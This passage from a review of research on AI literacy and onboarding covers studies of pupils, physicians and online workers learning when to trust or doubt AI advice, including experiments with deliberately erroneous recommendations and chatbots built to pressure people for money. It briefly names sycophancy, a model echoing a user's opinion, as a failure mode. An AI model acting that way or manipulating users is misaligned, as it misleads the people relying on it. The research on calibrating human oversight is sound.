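They doubt that the text made pupils averse to ChatGPT in general, because pupils would then have rejected more wrong answers too. That argument is weak, since rejection of wrong answers did rise by 7 points, and the sample was too small to show whether the rise was real. Some increase in general suspicion fits the figures at least as well.

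The task also gave pupils little chance to use what they had read. They couldn't ask ChatGPT again, and there were no facts to look up. The only real check was to solve the puzzle, which many pupils could not do, and a lesson on language models could not make up for the mathematics they lacked. Of the 69 times pupils rejected a wrong answer, they then chose the right option only 22 times (32%), while guessing would have produced about 25%.

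Pupils who thought for longer about wrong answers tended to adopt fewer of them, but the same was true of correct answers. The lesson's short length may not fully explain the results, since Puppart and Aru cite an earlier experiment in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. But that experiment used a simulated AI system, which people may trust differently from ChatGPT.

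Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, tested a longer course with younger pupils. Pupils aged about 13 to 15 at a French middle school attended a two-hour workshop, where they learned how language models generate text and why they make mistakes. As a class, they discussed common problems in the models' answers. Small groups then received a goal and a first prompt, predicted whether the prompt would produce a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt if necessary. The exercises did not use any of the science problems from the later test.

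The test took place two days later. Each pupil had 90 minutes to solve six science problems and could use a chatbot. The problems were on paper so that nobody could paste them into the chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and the pupil could use it or write another. Three of the suggested prompts contained the necessary information and three left out something important, but the pupils did not know this.

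Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the deficient prompts, compared with 66.7% in the control group. When they accepted one, they were more likely to ask the chatbot a follow-up question (59.2% against 27.9%). Their final answers were slightly better, averaging 11.4 points out of 20 against 10.3.

The two studies can be compared by how often pupils accepted good suggestions and how often they accepted bad ones. The suggestions were ChatGPT's answers in the Estonian study and prompts in the French one.

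| | Good suggestions accepted | Bad suggestions accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru: control text | 80.9% | 55.9% | 25.0 points |
| Puppart and Aru: full text | 63.2% | 48.7% | 14.5 points |
| Clerc and colleagues: no workshop | 79.2% | 66.7% | 12.5 points |
| Clerc and colleagues: workshop | 74.4% | 51.5% | 22.9 points |

The gap narrowed among the Estonian pupils and widened among the French ones, but neither study is large enough to establish that it changed. Clerc and colleagues calculated d′, which measures how well pupils told good prompts from bad. It averaged 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without it, but this difference could also be due to chance. The researchers suspect that the workshop helped pupils act on a problem more than it helped them notice one.

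Another of their results supports this. When pupils in the control group replaced a good prompt with their own, their answers scored about 4 points lower than when they accepted it. Workshop pupils' answers showed no such drop, presumably because these pupils knew what a new prompt had to include. The Estonian pupils had read similar advice on prompting but had no chance to use it in the lesson or the test.

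The tasks also differed in difficulty. A pupil can find what a prompt leaves out by comparing it with the exercise sheet, but usually has to solve a logic puzzle to see that an answer to it is wrong. The French results therefore show a modest form of transfer, in which pupils apply a procedure they have practised to a new subject, but are weaker evidence of whether they would catch a convincing false answer. When asked whether the chatbot was right, pupils from the workshop did distinguish better between answers to good and deficient prompts. However, Clerc and colleagues did not collect the conversations, to protect pupils' privacy, so they had to infer the quality of those answers from the type of prompt.

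The comparison between the French groups also has weaknesses. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes to the workshop or the control group according to the timetable, so one group may have been better at science or had a more encouraging teacher. The statistical analysis treated pupils, rather than classes, as independent units, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. The control group did nothing in place of the workshop. Roughly a quarter of the pupils who attended the workshop (27) missed the test because of scheduling at the end of the school year. If they were less motivated than their classmates, their absence made the workshop look more effective than it was. The final analysis included 76 pupils from the workshop and 40 from the control group.

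A two-day interval is long enough to show that pupils remembered something from the session, but a school would want to know whether they still wrote better prompts the following term.

Puppart and Aru recommend that future lessons also describe the strengths of language models and the kinds of task they do reliably. These descriptions need regular revision. Newer models do much better on the puzzles that GPT-4o failed in 2024, so anyone who still distrusts a chatbot on such puzzles will reject many correct answers.

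### Playing the part of a language model

Fan and colleagues tried a more unusual way of teaching how models work. In their online tutorial, LLMimic, the learner plays a language model in training. The tutorial takes about 15 minutes and has three stages, which correspond to how developers train a chatbot:

- In **pre-training**, the learner predicts the next token in a text.
- In **supervised fine-tuning**, the learner answers questions by imitating examples of good answers.
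- In **reinforcement learning from human feedback**, the learner compares two acceptable answers and picks the one that a model of people's preferences scores higher.

After each choice in the tutorial, a number shows whether the learner has done better or worse, much as a training program scores a model. Short explanations introduce ideas such as hallucination. Learners also produce persuasive messages about losing weight and see how a model can use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade people.

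The experiment randomly assigned 274 adults in the United States to take the tutorial or watch an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each participant then used one of three chatbots. One asked for donations to a children's charity, one tried to get money by any means for no specific cause, and one helped people book a hotel while promoting certain options as "featured".

Participants who had taken the tutorial had 42% lower odds of giving in to the chatbot. In terms of probability, if half of an untrained group gave in, about 37% of a trained group would. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from almost no effect to a reduction of about two thirds in the odds.

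People who have to answer for a decision benefit from resisting a manipulative chatbot, but not from resisting a helpful one. Fan and colleagues see some signs of discernment in their results. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had taken the tutorial offered more on average than the control group to the charity ($71.81 against $62.54) and less to the chatbot without a cause ($43.18 against $60.82). But these averages leave out everyone who refused, and no real money changed hands. The tutorial group was also less likely to comply in all three scenarios, including the charity appeal. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial seems to build a general resistance that does not distinguish manipulation from legitimate persuasion, which could lead people to reject some good advice, such as encouragement to exercise.

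It is also unclear which part of the tutorial worked. Participants who took it rated their AI literacy higher, at 55.2 against 51.4 on a ten-question scale with a maximum of 70. But people with higher scores were no less likely to comply, and there was no statistical evidence that literacy, as the questionnaire measured it, accounted for the effect. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, so it couldn't explain the difference either. Unlike the history video, the tutorial included lessons on persuasion, which may have mattered more than the role-play or any understanding of how models learn. A control group that learned about persuasion in an ordinary video would have helped separate these explanations.

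### Physicians who had already taken a course

Three randomised trials by researchers in Lahore, Pakistan, are closer to professional work than studies of school pupils and online volunteers, who are not responsible for patients. All three involved physicians who had taken a course on AI. The results are not evidence about the course's effect, because the researchers randomised access to AI, errors in its advice or cues about its accuracy, but never the training.

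*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial that ran from December 2024 to May 2025. After their training, the physicians had 75 minutes to work through up to six written cases. The researchers randomly assigned them to use conventional resources either alone or with a language model. LUMS, the Lahore university where the lead researcher works, identifies the model as GPT-4o. Experts scored the physicians' diagnoses, the evidence they gave for and against each diagnosis, and the next steps they proposed.

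Of the 58 physicians who finished the trial, those with access to the model scored an average of 71.4%, and those without it scored 42.6%. Both groups took about the same time per case. Both had also taken the course, so the difference in scores measures the benefit of access to the model.

The model alone scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the physicians who used it. Some of this gap may come from the scoring, since a chatbot writes out all the evidence for and against a diagnosis and a busy physician may not. But the gap also suggests that even trained physicians didn't use good advice. A course that dwells on AI's failures is unlikely to change that.

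*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested what happens when the advice is wrong. The 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour course, much longer than the lessons in the school studies, on the capabilities of language models, prompting and the critical evaluation of AI output. Each physician diagnosed six cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases, and the others received recommendations without errors. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations.

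Physicians who had error-free recommendations scored 84.9%, and those who had some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. The first group's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. The score averages all six cases, so if both groups did equally well on the three without errors, the second group scored about 28 points lower on the three flawed cases.

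The researchers attribute the loss to automation bias, but the comparison group received correct recommendations on every case, so part of the difference may come from help that the other group lacked. In the earlier trial, trained physicians without a model scored far lower than either of these groups. A third group working without AI would have separated the two effects.

Even so, twenty hours of instruction, including practice in critical evaluation, did not fully protect physicians from wrong advice they were free to ignore. A hospital that relies on a course to justify its use of AI should expect some errors to get through. But the trial does not show that the course failed, since untrained physicians might have done even worse.

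In the most recent trial, researchers gave trained physicians help at the moment of decision. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* involved 72 physicians, who could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases. Three of the recommendations contained clinically significant errors. Some randomly chosen physicians also received two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, to set realistic expectations. The second was a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic-light colour. The researchers averaged ratings from three language models of different families to produce it.

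Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without them (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the cues together, so it does not show whether either would have worked alone. The traffic light seems the more promising of the two because it indicates which of six recommendations to doubt, the step at which general instruction is weakest. A course can teach general accuracy figures, but they do not indicate which recommendation to doubt.

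The traffic light can also mislead physicians. If all three models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light will be green beside a wrong diagnosis. The physician may then trust the diagnosis more than she would have without any signal, as Chanda's physicians trusted wrong answers with citations that appeared to support them. A course could prepare users for this by explaining where the rating comes from, though the trial did not test whether that would help.

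### Comparison with physicians in other trials

Everyone in the Lahore trials had taken a course, so there was no untrained group for comparison. A similar trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, may offer a rough comparison. It involved 50 physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises the results. Physicians with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those using only conventional resources, a difference that could be due to chance. The model by itself scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

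Access to a model raised scores by more than 27 points in Lahore, but by about 2 in Goh and colleagues' trial. One possible explanation is that the Lahore physicians had learned how to use the model. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* therefore suggests that AI support may help more when physicians also receive AI literacy training.

The physicians in Lahore may also simply have had much more room for improvement. Without a model, they scored an average of 42.6%, while those in Goh and colleagues' trial had a median of 74%, though the scores are not strictly comparable. With the model, the Lahore physicians did about as well as the other physicians had done without it. They also used a newer model, GPT-4o instead of GPT-4, and had 75 minutes instead of 60. They worked in a different health system, which LUMS describes as having too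 few specialists and high patient loads. Any of these differences could have affected the benefit from AI, so comparing the two trials can't isolate the effect of the course.

The task can also change the result. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* describes a randomised trial in which 92 physicians had to decide how to manage patients rather than diagnose them. Access to GPT-4 did improve their performance. If the same model can help with one kind of decision and make little difference to another, a gap between the results of two trials is weak evidence that training helps.

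## Correcting users' mental models of a particular system

A physician cannot learn from a general course that her hospital's tool misses small bleeds on scans from the new machine. She can learn this through onboarding, which is structured teaching about one AI system before a person works with it. Onboarding also has to address what people already believe. Most users have expectations of a tool from its name, its advertising, or an earlier version, and they draw conclusions from the first few answers they get.

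Even a system's name can mislead users. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (Nordhoff, 2024) cites a comparison of the names of five driver-assistance systems, all of which need constant supervision. People were most likely to think it was safe to take their hands off the wheel or do other things while driving if the name was "Autopilot".

### How a false belief leads to a bad decision

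Few users have time to check everything, so they check where they expect errors. The physician expected the tool to make no errors on images from the new scanner, so she missed the bleed. A colleague hears about the case and decides that the tool is useless on that scanner, although it still finds large bleeds there. When it correctly flags one, he expects a false alarm, mistakes the bright patch for an imaging fault and overrules the tool.

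Small mistakes in a belief can matter a great deal. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had online workers play a game in which an AI system called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. A worker who accepted Marvin's answer earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. The worker could instead press a button to get the correct answer, which earned and cost nothing. If p is the probability that Marvin is right about an object, accepting pays on average when

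4p − 16(1 − p) > 0, which means p > 0.8

A worker who believes Marvin is 85% accurate on red squares should accept every answer about them, while one who believes it is 75% accurate should accept none. An error of ten percentage points in this estimate can therefore change every decision the worker makes about that kind of object.

Experience corrects such beliefs only if people find out when they were wrong. Workers in the game learned the result after every choice, but a physician who sends a patient home may never hear that a bleed was missed. People who intervene have a different problem, because they don't see what the system would have done without them. A driver who always takes over at a certain junction will never learn whether he needs to. In interviews with 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance systems, Nordhoff found that some had taken over because they feared a crash and could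 not say afterwards whether the car would have corrected itself.

### Correcting a belief step by step

A trainer can make up for the missing feedback in five steps: ask for predictions, find the false belief, show a case that contradicts it, explain the cause, and test the user on new cases.

Suppose the trainer shows the physician 20 past scans, ten from each scanner, and asks her whether the tool will get each one right. She expects it to be right on nine of the ten scans from each scanner. In fact it is right on nine from the old scanner and five from the new one, so her expectations are accurate for the old scanner and much too high for the new one.

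The predictions show where she goes wrong but not why, so the trainer also asks for her reasons. She may think the scanner makes no difference, or assume that someone retested the tool after the change. She may also not know which scanner produced an image. In that case she needs to learn where the screen displays the scanner's name, and explaining the training data would not help.

To show a physician that the scanner affects the tool's results, the trainer needs two scans that differ in little besides the scanner used, such as scans of two small bleeds of similar size in the same part of the brain. The tool flags the bleed on the scan from the old scanner and misses the one from the new scanner. The physician should predict the results before she sees them, because otherwise she may decide afterwards that she had expected the miss.

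The trainer then explains why the tool failed, which helps the user judge where else to be wary. If it failed because the new images differ from those the developer trained it on, she should also be wary after the scanner's settings change or its software is upgraded. That cause gives her no reason to distrust a different tool that reads laboratory results.

The final test uses new scans, including some from the new scanner that the tool reads correctly. If she now rejects all the tool's readings of scans from that machine, she has drawn too broad a lesson from the example, which Bansal and colleagues call an over-generalised belief. If she looks more closely only at the part of the brain where she saw the miss, her lesson is too narrow, and they call the belief over-fitted.

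They followed one worker who made the second kind of mistake several times. Marvin was wrong about all small circles, whatever their colour. After losing money on a small red circle, the worker began to overrule Marvin on small red circles but still accepted its answers about small blue ones. She learned about the blue ones after more losses, then made another mistake on a red one. She realised only then that colour was irrelevant, and she made the best choice every time after that. Most of her mistakes came before about the 45th round. A trainer who had asked her after the first loss what Marvin would do with a small blue circle could have found the gap in her understanding much sooner.

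The French school workshop used part of this method by having pupils predict whether a prompt would work and then try it. The workshop did not include finding out what each pupil believed, which takes time with a class but is practical with a few physicians.

### What carries over from automation

The idea of training an operator's mental model is much older than current AI. An autopilot or a cruise control has a short list of modes, and engineers have written down what it does in each. A trainer can therefore teach people how to tell which mode is active, what the system will do next and what it cannot do. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) cites research on accidents and incidents in which pilots misunderstood what the automatic throttle was doing. It also cites a study of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. In that study,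 drivers who understood how the system worked were better at overriding unsafe behaviour than drivers who only knew how to use the controls.

Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX are the best-known example of operators who lacked this knowledge. The aircraft had software that could push the nose down by moving a surface on the tail, based on readings from a single sensor. Boeing left the software out of the pilots' manuals, assuming that crews would recognise a malfunction as a familiar fault and use a procedure they already knew. In 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered the software repeatedly on a flight from Jakarta. The pilots tried to counteract it without knowing what it was, and the aircraft crashed.

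Airlines then received a warning and a reminder of the procedure, which was to cut power to the motor that moved the tail surface. When the same thing happened in Ethiopia in 2019, the crew cut the power but could not then move the surface by hand, and that aircraft crashed too. The first crew failed the knowledge condition through no fault of their own. The second crew knew more but had too little control, and better teaching about the software would not have made the surface easier to move by hand.

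The five steps can be used without changes for AI systems, but a language model has no equivalent of the list of modes. The model accepts any request in ordinary words and handles all requests by the same process, so nothing on the screen shows the user when it has moved from a task it does well to one it does badly. *Determinants of LLM-Assisted Decision-Making* (Eigner and Händler, 2024) lists several ways in which language models fail, and two of them make teaching especially difficult. One is sycophancy, which means repeating the user's opinion back to her. Whether it occurs depends partly on what the user has written, so two physicians with the same patient may get different errors. The other is that the reasons a model gives for an answer may not be the real ones, so the trainer has to find the cause of an error by testing.

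### Which error boundaries people can learn

A system's error boundary separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. Bansal and colleagues used their game to find out what makes an error boundary easy to learn. They varied how long a description of the errors had to be, how many features each object had, and how reliably the description separated right answers from wrong ones. Because the researchers had generated the correct answers at random, workers could not learn to judge the objects themselves and could do well only by learning when to trust Marvin.

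Marvin's failures were easier to learn when they could be described briefly. Workers earned more when it failed on, say, red squares than when it failed on red squares and small circles. They generally earned less as the number of visible features rose, because each error had more possible explanations. This is a problem for anyone who works with medical scans or legal documents, which have far more features than a coloured shape.

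Reliability made the biggest difference. The table shows the error rates in four versions of the game and the average result of accepting Marvin's answer, calculated from the payments.

| Error rate, objects that fit the description | Error rate, other objects | Accepting, objects that fit | Accepting, other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −16 cents | +4 cents |
| 85% | 0% | −13 cents | +4 cents |
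| 70% | 0% | −10 cents | +4 cents |
| 85% | 15% | −13 cents | +1 cent |

In every version, the best policy is to overrule Marvin on objects that fit the description and accept its answers on the rest. In the first three versions, the share of workers who made the right choice rose over the game until it reached 100%. In the last version, where Marvin also made errors on objects that didn't fit the description, the share stayed close to 50% throughout.

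The payments may explain part of this. In the last version, trusting Marvin on the other objects earned an average of only 1 cent, and a single error cost 16 cents, so workers had little reason to find out when they could trust it. The results may also overstate people's ability to learn, because the researchers removed the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to exclude those who were not trying, and some of them may have tried and failed.

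Language models resemble the last version of the game. A user may notice that a chatbot is bad at obscure references, but it gets some of them right and also makes mistakes on well-known ones. Bansal and colleagues give three reasons why an error boundary may be blurred in this way: the system may have learned a simplified rule that gets some cases wrong, the outcome may be partly random, or the user may be unable to see the features on which the errors depend. The third reason applies to the physician if the tool reacts to image grain too fine for her to see. Two scans then look the same to her, and she cannot tell why the tool failed on one of them.

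In such cases a trainer should not expect people to work out the boundary for themselves. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers test a system for patterns in its performance and tell users how it does on particular groups of cases. When the boundary is blurred, the description should include error rates for both sides, for example that the tool misses 40% of small bleeds on the new scanner and 5% elsewhere. A physician who hears only the first rate may conclude that she needn't check the other cases.

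Even experts with a good sense of a system's weaknesses have trouble with exceptions. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021), 18 clinicians labeled the medical terms in patients' notes, using a vocabulary of more than 400,000 labels. For each term they selected, they saw ten suggested labels and could search for others. Each clinician worked for about eight hours, and they were generally good at judging when to search. But when the right label was missing from a list where they would have expected to find it, they accepted a substandard one. More skilled clinicians were no less prone to this misplaced trust. A trainer could use these cases as examples that contradict users' mental models, since they show where a mostly accurate model leads to mistakes.

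It is unclear how much of this applies to other systems. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared different patterns of AI error, so the advice on what people can learn still relies heavily on results from a game with coloured shapes.

### Better understanding without better oversight

Explaining the cause is the step trainers are most likely to overdo, because technical staff find it easy to describe how a system works. Rismani and colleagues tested whether such an explanation improves oversight. They randomly assigned 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants to watch one of two videos about the same assistant. One video took about four minutes and explained how to use the assistant. The other took about nine minutes and also explained how it worked: a language model generates likely continuations of the text, the program filters them, and the user's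 instructions influence the result.

Each participant then had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a job. When they pressed a key, the assistant displayed up to five suggestions for the next sentence. The researchers had deliberately put a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions. A person could recognise and correct these mistakes without expert knowledge.

The longer video did teach people more. For example, 79% of those who had watched it knew that the program filtered its suggestions, compared with 21% of the other group. But it did not make them more careful:

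| | Video on use only | Video on use and workings |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted suggestions that contained a mistake | 14.6% | 22.6% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted per 100 words | 0.6 | 1.1 |

The difference in the first row could be due to chance (p = 0.084), while the difference in the second was statistically significant (p = 0.015). Grammarly, a commercial grammar checker, also found significantly more errors per word in the finished letters of the group that knew how the assistant worked. Both groups chose flawed suggestions less often than the roughly 40% expected from picking at random.

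Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation may have made the assistant seem more competent and so led people to trust it too much. People who had heard the explanation rated the assistant as easier to use (4.38 against 3.88 out of 5), but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of ratings compared. The researchers also suggest that these participants paid more attention to the content of the suggestions than to the spelling. The letters were about equally good in relevance, flow and tone with or without the explanation.

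The evidence that the explanation did harm is weak, and it would be safer to conclude that the explanation failed to help. The researchers looked at the accepted mistakes only after they had found more errors in the letters, and did not adjust for the extra comparisons. Only 10 of the 24 people in the group with the longer video were native speakers of English, compared with 16 in the other group. When the researchers accounted for this, the difference in flawed suggestions per word was no longer significant (p = 0.073). A pilot with eight people had the opposite result, with 11% of accepted suggestions flawed among those who knew how the assistant worked and 22% among those who did not.

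The content of the video helps explain that failure. Knowing that a language model predicts likely continuations does not help anyone spot a misspelled word, and in this experiment the mistakes came from a separate instruction to insert them. Learning that the program filters its suggestions may even have led participants to think it had already removed the bad ones. By contrast, a driver who understands the operating logic of a cruise control has some idea of when it will fail. A trainer should therefore explain as much about how a system works as helps users predict its errors, and then check that their predictions have improved. A quiz on how the system works would not reveal the problem, since these participants did well on one.

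### When an update makes a correct belief false

Updates can change the errors that users have learned to expect from a system. Rismani and colleagues point out that frequent updates can quickly make people's mental models of writing assistants outdated, and argue against relying on a single lesson at the start. Bansal and colleagues summarise their earlier experiments, in which even updating to a more accurate system could lead to worse results, because the new version failed on cases where people had learned to trust the system.

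An update's backward compatibility is the percentage of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Suppose the old version of a diagnostic tool is right on 900 of 1,000 scans, and a physician knows exactly which 100 it gets wrong. She reads those herself, correctly, and accepts the tool's answer on the rest, so all 1,000 patients get the right diagnosis. The new version is right on 940 scans. It corrects 90 of the old errors but introduces 50 new ones, so its backward compatibility is 850 ÷ 900, or 94%. If the physician keeps reading the same 100 scans and accepting the tool's answer on the rest, she accepts the 50 new errors. The tool's accuracy has risen from 90% to 94%, but the share of correct diagnoses has fallen from 100% to 95%. She also still reads 90 scans that the tool now gets right.

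Developers can reduce the problem by penalising new errors more heavily than old ones when they train the update. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) notes that an update with fewer new errors may be less accurate overall. The paper tries to improve this trade-off by fitting the update to each user, and the gains varied widely between users. Some new errors will remain, and users have to learn about them.

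Retraining can be limited to the cases where the old and new versions give different results, which the deployer can find by running both on the same past cases. Users learn from these to start checking the kinds of cases that only the old version got right, and that they can stop checking the kinds that only the new version gets right. The trainer can go through the five steps again with these cases, since what the user correctly learned about the old version is now the false belief to correct. This should happen before the new version goes into use. If nobody tells the physician about the update, she cannot know that her training is out of date, and it would be unfair to hold her to it. If the new errors follow no pattern that anyone can describe, retraining will not restore her earlier performance, and the hospital may do better to keep the old version until it has arranged more checks.

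Some users have learned on their own to retest a system after each update. One of the Tesla drivers in Nordhoff's interviews tried each software update on the same stretches of road, and if the system did something really bad a few times, he stopped using it until the next update. Others learned of changes only when the car behaved unexpectedly. Drivers blamed sudden, unexplained braking on Tesla's switch from radar to cameras, and one stopped using the system for about a month after his car slowed almost instantly from 80 to about 40 miles an hour on a motorway in perfect weather. The interviewees were mostly enthusiasts from online forums, and 30% were engineers, so ordinary users are probably less thorough.

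People who test an update on their own are also likely to miss infrequent faults. If an update causes a failure on one drive in 20, a driver who tries it ten times has a 60% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and would need 59 drives to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure. A hospital with archived scans can run several hundred of them through both the old and new versions of a system before any physician has to rely on the new one.

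## Teaching with selected examples and feedback

An archive of several hundred scans can show where a tool fails, but no physician has time to study them all. A trainer with an hour might get through ten. If errors are rare, ten cases picked at random may not include any. A set made up only of errors may teach physicians to distrust the tool everywhere. The most useful examples are cases where physicians would otherwise misjudge whether to rely on the tool, and where the lesson applies to many other cases.

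### Choosing the examples that prevent the most mistakes

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, turned this choice into a calculation. They start from a simple model of a user who either hands each case to the AI or decides it herself. At first she follows a habit, such as handing over any case she finds difficult. Each example she studies teaches her either to rely on the AI or not to, and she applies that lesson instead of her habit when a new case is similar enough to the example. If the lessons from several such examples conflict, she gives more weight to the more similar ones. The model draws on cognitive science research suggesting that people make complex decisions by recalling similar experiences.

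In the model, the final decision on case i is

M(zᵢ, aᵢ; D) = the AI's answer if r = 1, or the user's own answer if r = 0

Here zᵢ is what the user sees of the case, aᵢ is the message the AI shows her, and r is her choice to rely on the AI (1) or not (0). D is the set of examples she has studied. Each example has a threshold γ for how similar a new case must be for the lesson to apply, so a lesson with a low γ covers many cases. D affects the decision only through r, under the model's assumption that the examples change when she relies on the AI but not how well she does the task herself.

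The aim is to find the set D that minimises

L(D) = Σ l(M(zᵢ, aᵢ; D), yᵢ)

where yᵢ is the correct answer to case i and l is the cost of the decision, for instance 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The sum Σ runs over a collection of past cases that the developer did not use to train the AI. With these costs, L(D) is the number of mistakes the user would make on the past cases after studying the examples in D.

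There are more than a billion trillion ways to choose nine examples from 1,000 past cases, which is too many to try. The method therefore adds one example at a time, each time picking the example and threshold that most reduce L(D), given the examples already chosen.

Suppose a hospital has found three groups of cases in which its physicians misjudge the tool for head scans. Group A is scans from the new scanner, group B is small bleeds, and some cases are in both. Group C is patients with metal implants, for whom physicians tend to overrule the tool although it is usually right. The invented figures below show how many mistakes an example from each group would prevent.

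| Example from | Mistakes prevented if taught alone | Further mistakes prevented if taught after A |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10 | – |
| Group B | 9 (6 of them also in A) | 3 |
| Group C | 5 (none of them in A or B) | 5 |

The method selects A first, then C, because C prevents five more mistakes while B would prevent only three more. Together, A and C prevent 15 mistakes. A trainer who ranked the groups by the first column and taught the top two, A and B, would prevent only 13.

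Choosing one example at a time can still miss the best set. Suppose instead that B and C each prevented nine mistakes with no overlap, and that A prevented ten, five of them shared with B and five with C. The method would choose A first, then add B or C, and prevent 14 mistakes, although B and C together would prevent 18. Mozannar and colleagues proved that the method prevents at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the mistakes that the best set of the same size would prevent. The proof assumes that each lesson gives the right advice for every past case it covers, and that the user learns exactly as the model describes.

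The method also needs information about the user. In one set of simulations with 30 examples, users' accuracy was 6.4 percentage points below what they would have achieved by always choosing correctly when to rely on the AI. The shortfall rose only to 6.9 points when the method lacked information about users' initial habits, but to 13.5 points when it lacked information about which cases they tended to get wrong. Users who had no teaching fell 16.7 points short. A hospital would therefore need records of how its physicians perform without the tool before it could choose good examples for them.

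Each example then becomes a short exercise. The user tries the case, then learns the correct answer, the AI's answer and whether she should have relied on it. She sees two similar cases that show the limits of the lesson, one where she should rely on the AI and one where she should not. Finally, she writes down the lesson in her own words and can consult it later.

### Only half of the learners drew the right lesson

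Mozannar and colleagues tested the method on online workers, who answered questions about passages from Wikipedia. For each question, a worker could write an answer or press a button to let an AI system answer. The researchers simulated the AI so that it was always right on some topics, such as music or soccer, and always wrong on others. Each example therefore had one correct lesson, that the AI was good or bad at a certain topic.

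Fifty workers studied nine examples and then answered 15 questions, eight of which the AI would get wrong. They couldn't see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it, so they had to rely on what they had learned. Another 50 workers had no teaching but could see the AI's answer. The scores below are percentages that measure how closely the words of an answer matched those of the correct one.

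| | All questions | Questions given to the AI | Questions answered by the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught, all 50 workers | 58.2 | 50.7 | 67.6 |
| Taught, accurate lessons (25) | 62.8 | 53.4 | 73.9 |
| Taught, inaccurate lessons (25) | 53.5 | 50.0 | 60.6 |
| Not taught, AI's answer visible | 57.6 | 57.8 | 57.6 |

Overall, the taught workers, who couldn't see the AI's answers, did about as well as the untaught workers, who could. In MIT News' *When should someone trust an AI assistant's predictions?*, Mozannar concluded that people who had been through the teaching could simulate the AI's answer as well as if they had seen it. But there was no third group with neither the teaching nor the AI's answers, so it is impossible to tell how much the teaching contributed.

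Only half of the taught workers wrote accurate lessons. Some of the others wrote irrelevant lessons, and some wrote lessons that were too broad, such as that the AI was good at questions about people when it was good at questions about musicians. Workers with accurate lessons scored 63%, the other taught workers scored 54%, and the untaught group scored just over 57%.

The researchers randomised who received the teaching but could not randomise who understood it, so the nine-point difference may not be an effect of learning the correct lesson. Careful readers were probably more likely both to work out the lesson and to find the answer in a passage, so they might have scored higher even without the teaching.

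The breakdown of the scores supports this explanation. A worker who knows the AI's weak topics should give it mainly questions that it will get right. The AI was right on 7 of the 15 questions, so a worker who handed over questions at random would score about 47% on them. Workers with accurate lessons scored only 53% on the questions they handed over, and other workers scored 50%. The gap was much larger on questions that workers answered themselves (74% against 61%). Reading skill matters most on those questions, though knowing which ones to keep may also have helped. Mozannar told MIT News that people with accurate lessons did not always follow their own rules.

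In another comparison, which was randomised, a further 50 workers studied examples chosen with LIME, a technique that identifies the words behind an AI's answer. Fourteen of them wrote accurate lessons, compared with 25 in the main group, so the new method seems to teach more people the right lesson. But the LIME group did not see the pairs of contrasting cases, and those pairs may have helped more than the choice of examples.

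### Selected examples compared with random ones

Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, had already compared selected examples with random ones and found no advantage to the selected ones. They wanted to teach people to recognise fake hotel reviews by showing them what a model with 86% accuracy had learned. Learners guessed whether each of ten reviews was fake. After each guess, they saw the right answer, the model's prediction and the ten words that had most influenced that prediction.

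Lai and colleagues selected the reviews in two ways. The first set covered as many of the model's important words as possible. The second also repeated important words after a gap of at least three reviews, because education research suggests that spaced repetition helps people remember. Other groups received random examples, written guidelines, or guidelines combined with the spaced examples. In all, 480 online workers, including a group without training, then judged 20 new reviews without the model's help.

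Every kind of tutorial brought accuracy to about 60%, and the differences between them could be due to chance. Only the groups with random examples or with guidelines alone did significantly better than the untrained group. The combination of guidelines and spaced examples was the most popular, and 90% of those who received it called it useful, though they did no better than the other trained groups.

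Interviews with 16 students help explain the small gains. Of the 12 who had studied examples, seven simply memorised words or matched patterns. They learned, for instance, that "Chicago" was a sign of a fake review, but not that people who imagine a hotel stay tend to name the city instead of specific places. All 12 were confused about why the model had highlighted certain words. Learners who don't know why a word matters can't tell when it is misleading, so well-chosen examples may not be enough without explanations.

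The tutorials also had a different purpose from Mozannar's. They taught people how the model recognised fake reviews but not when it was wrong. The model had classified all ten examples correctly, so the examples could not show learners which kinds of reviews it got wrong.

### Regions that a program finds and describes

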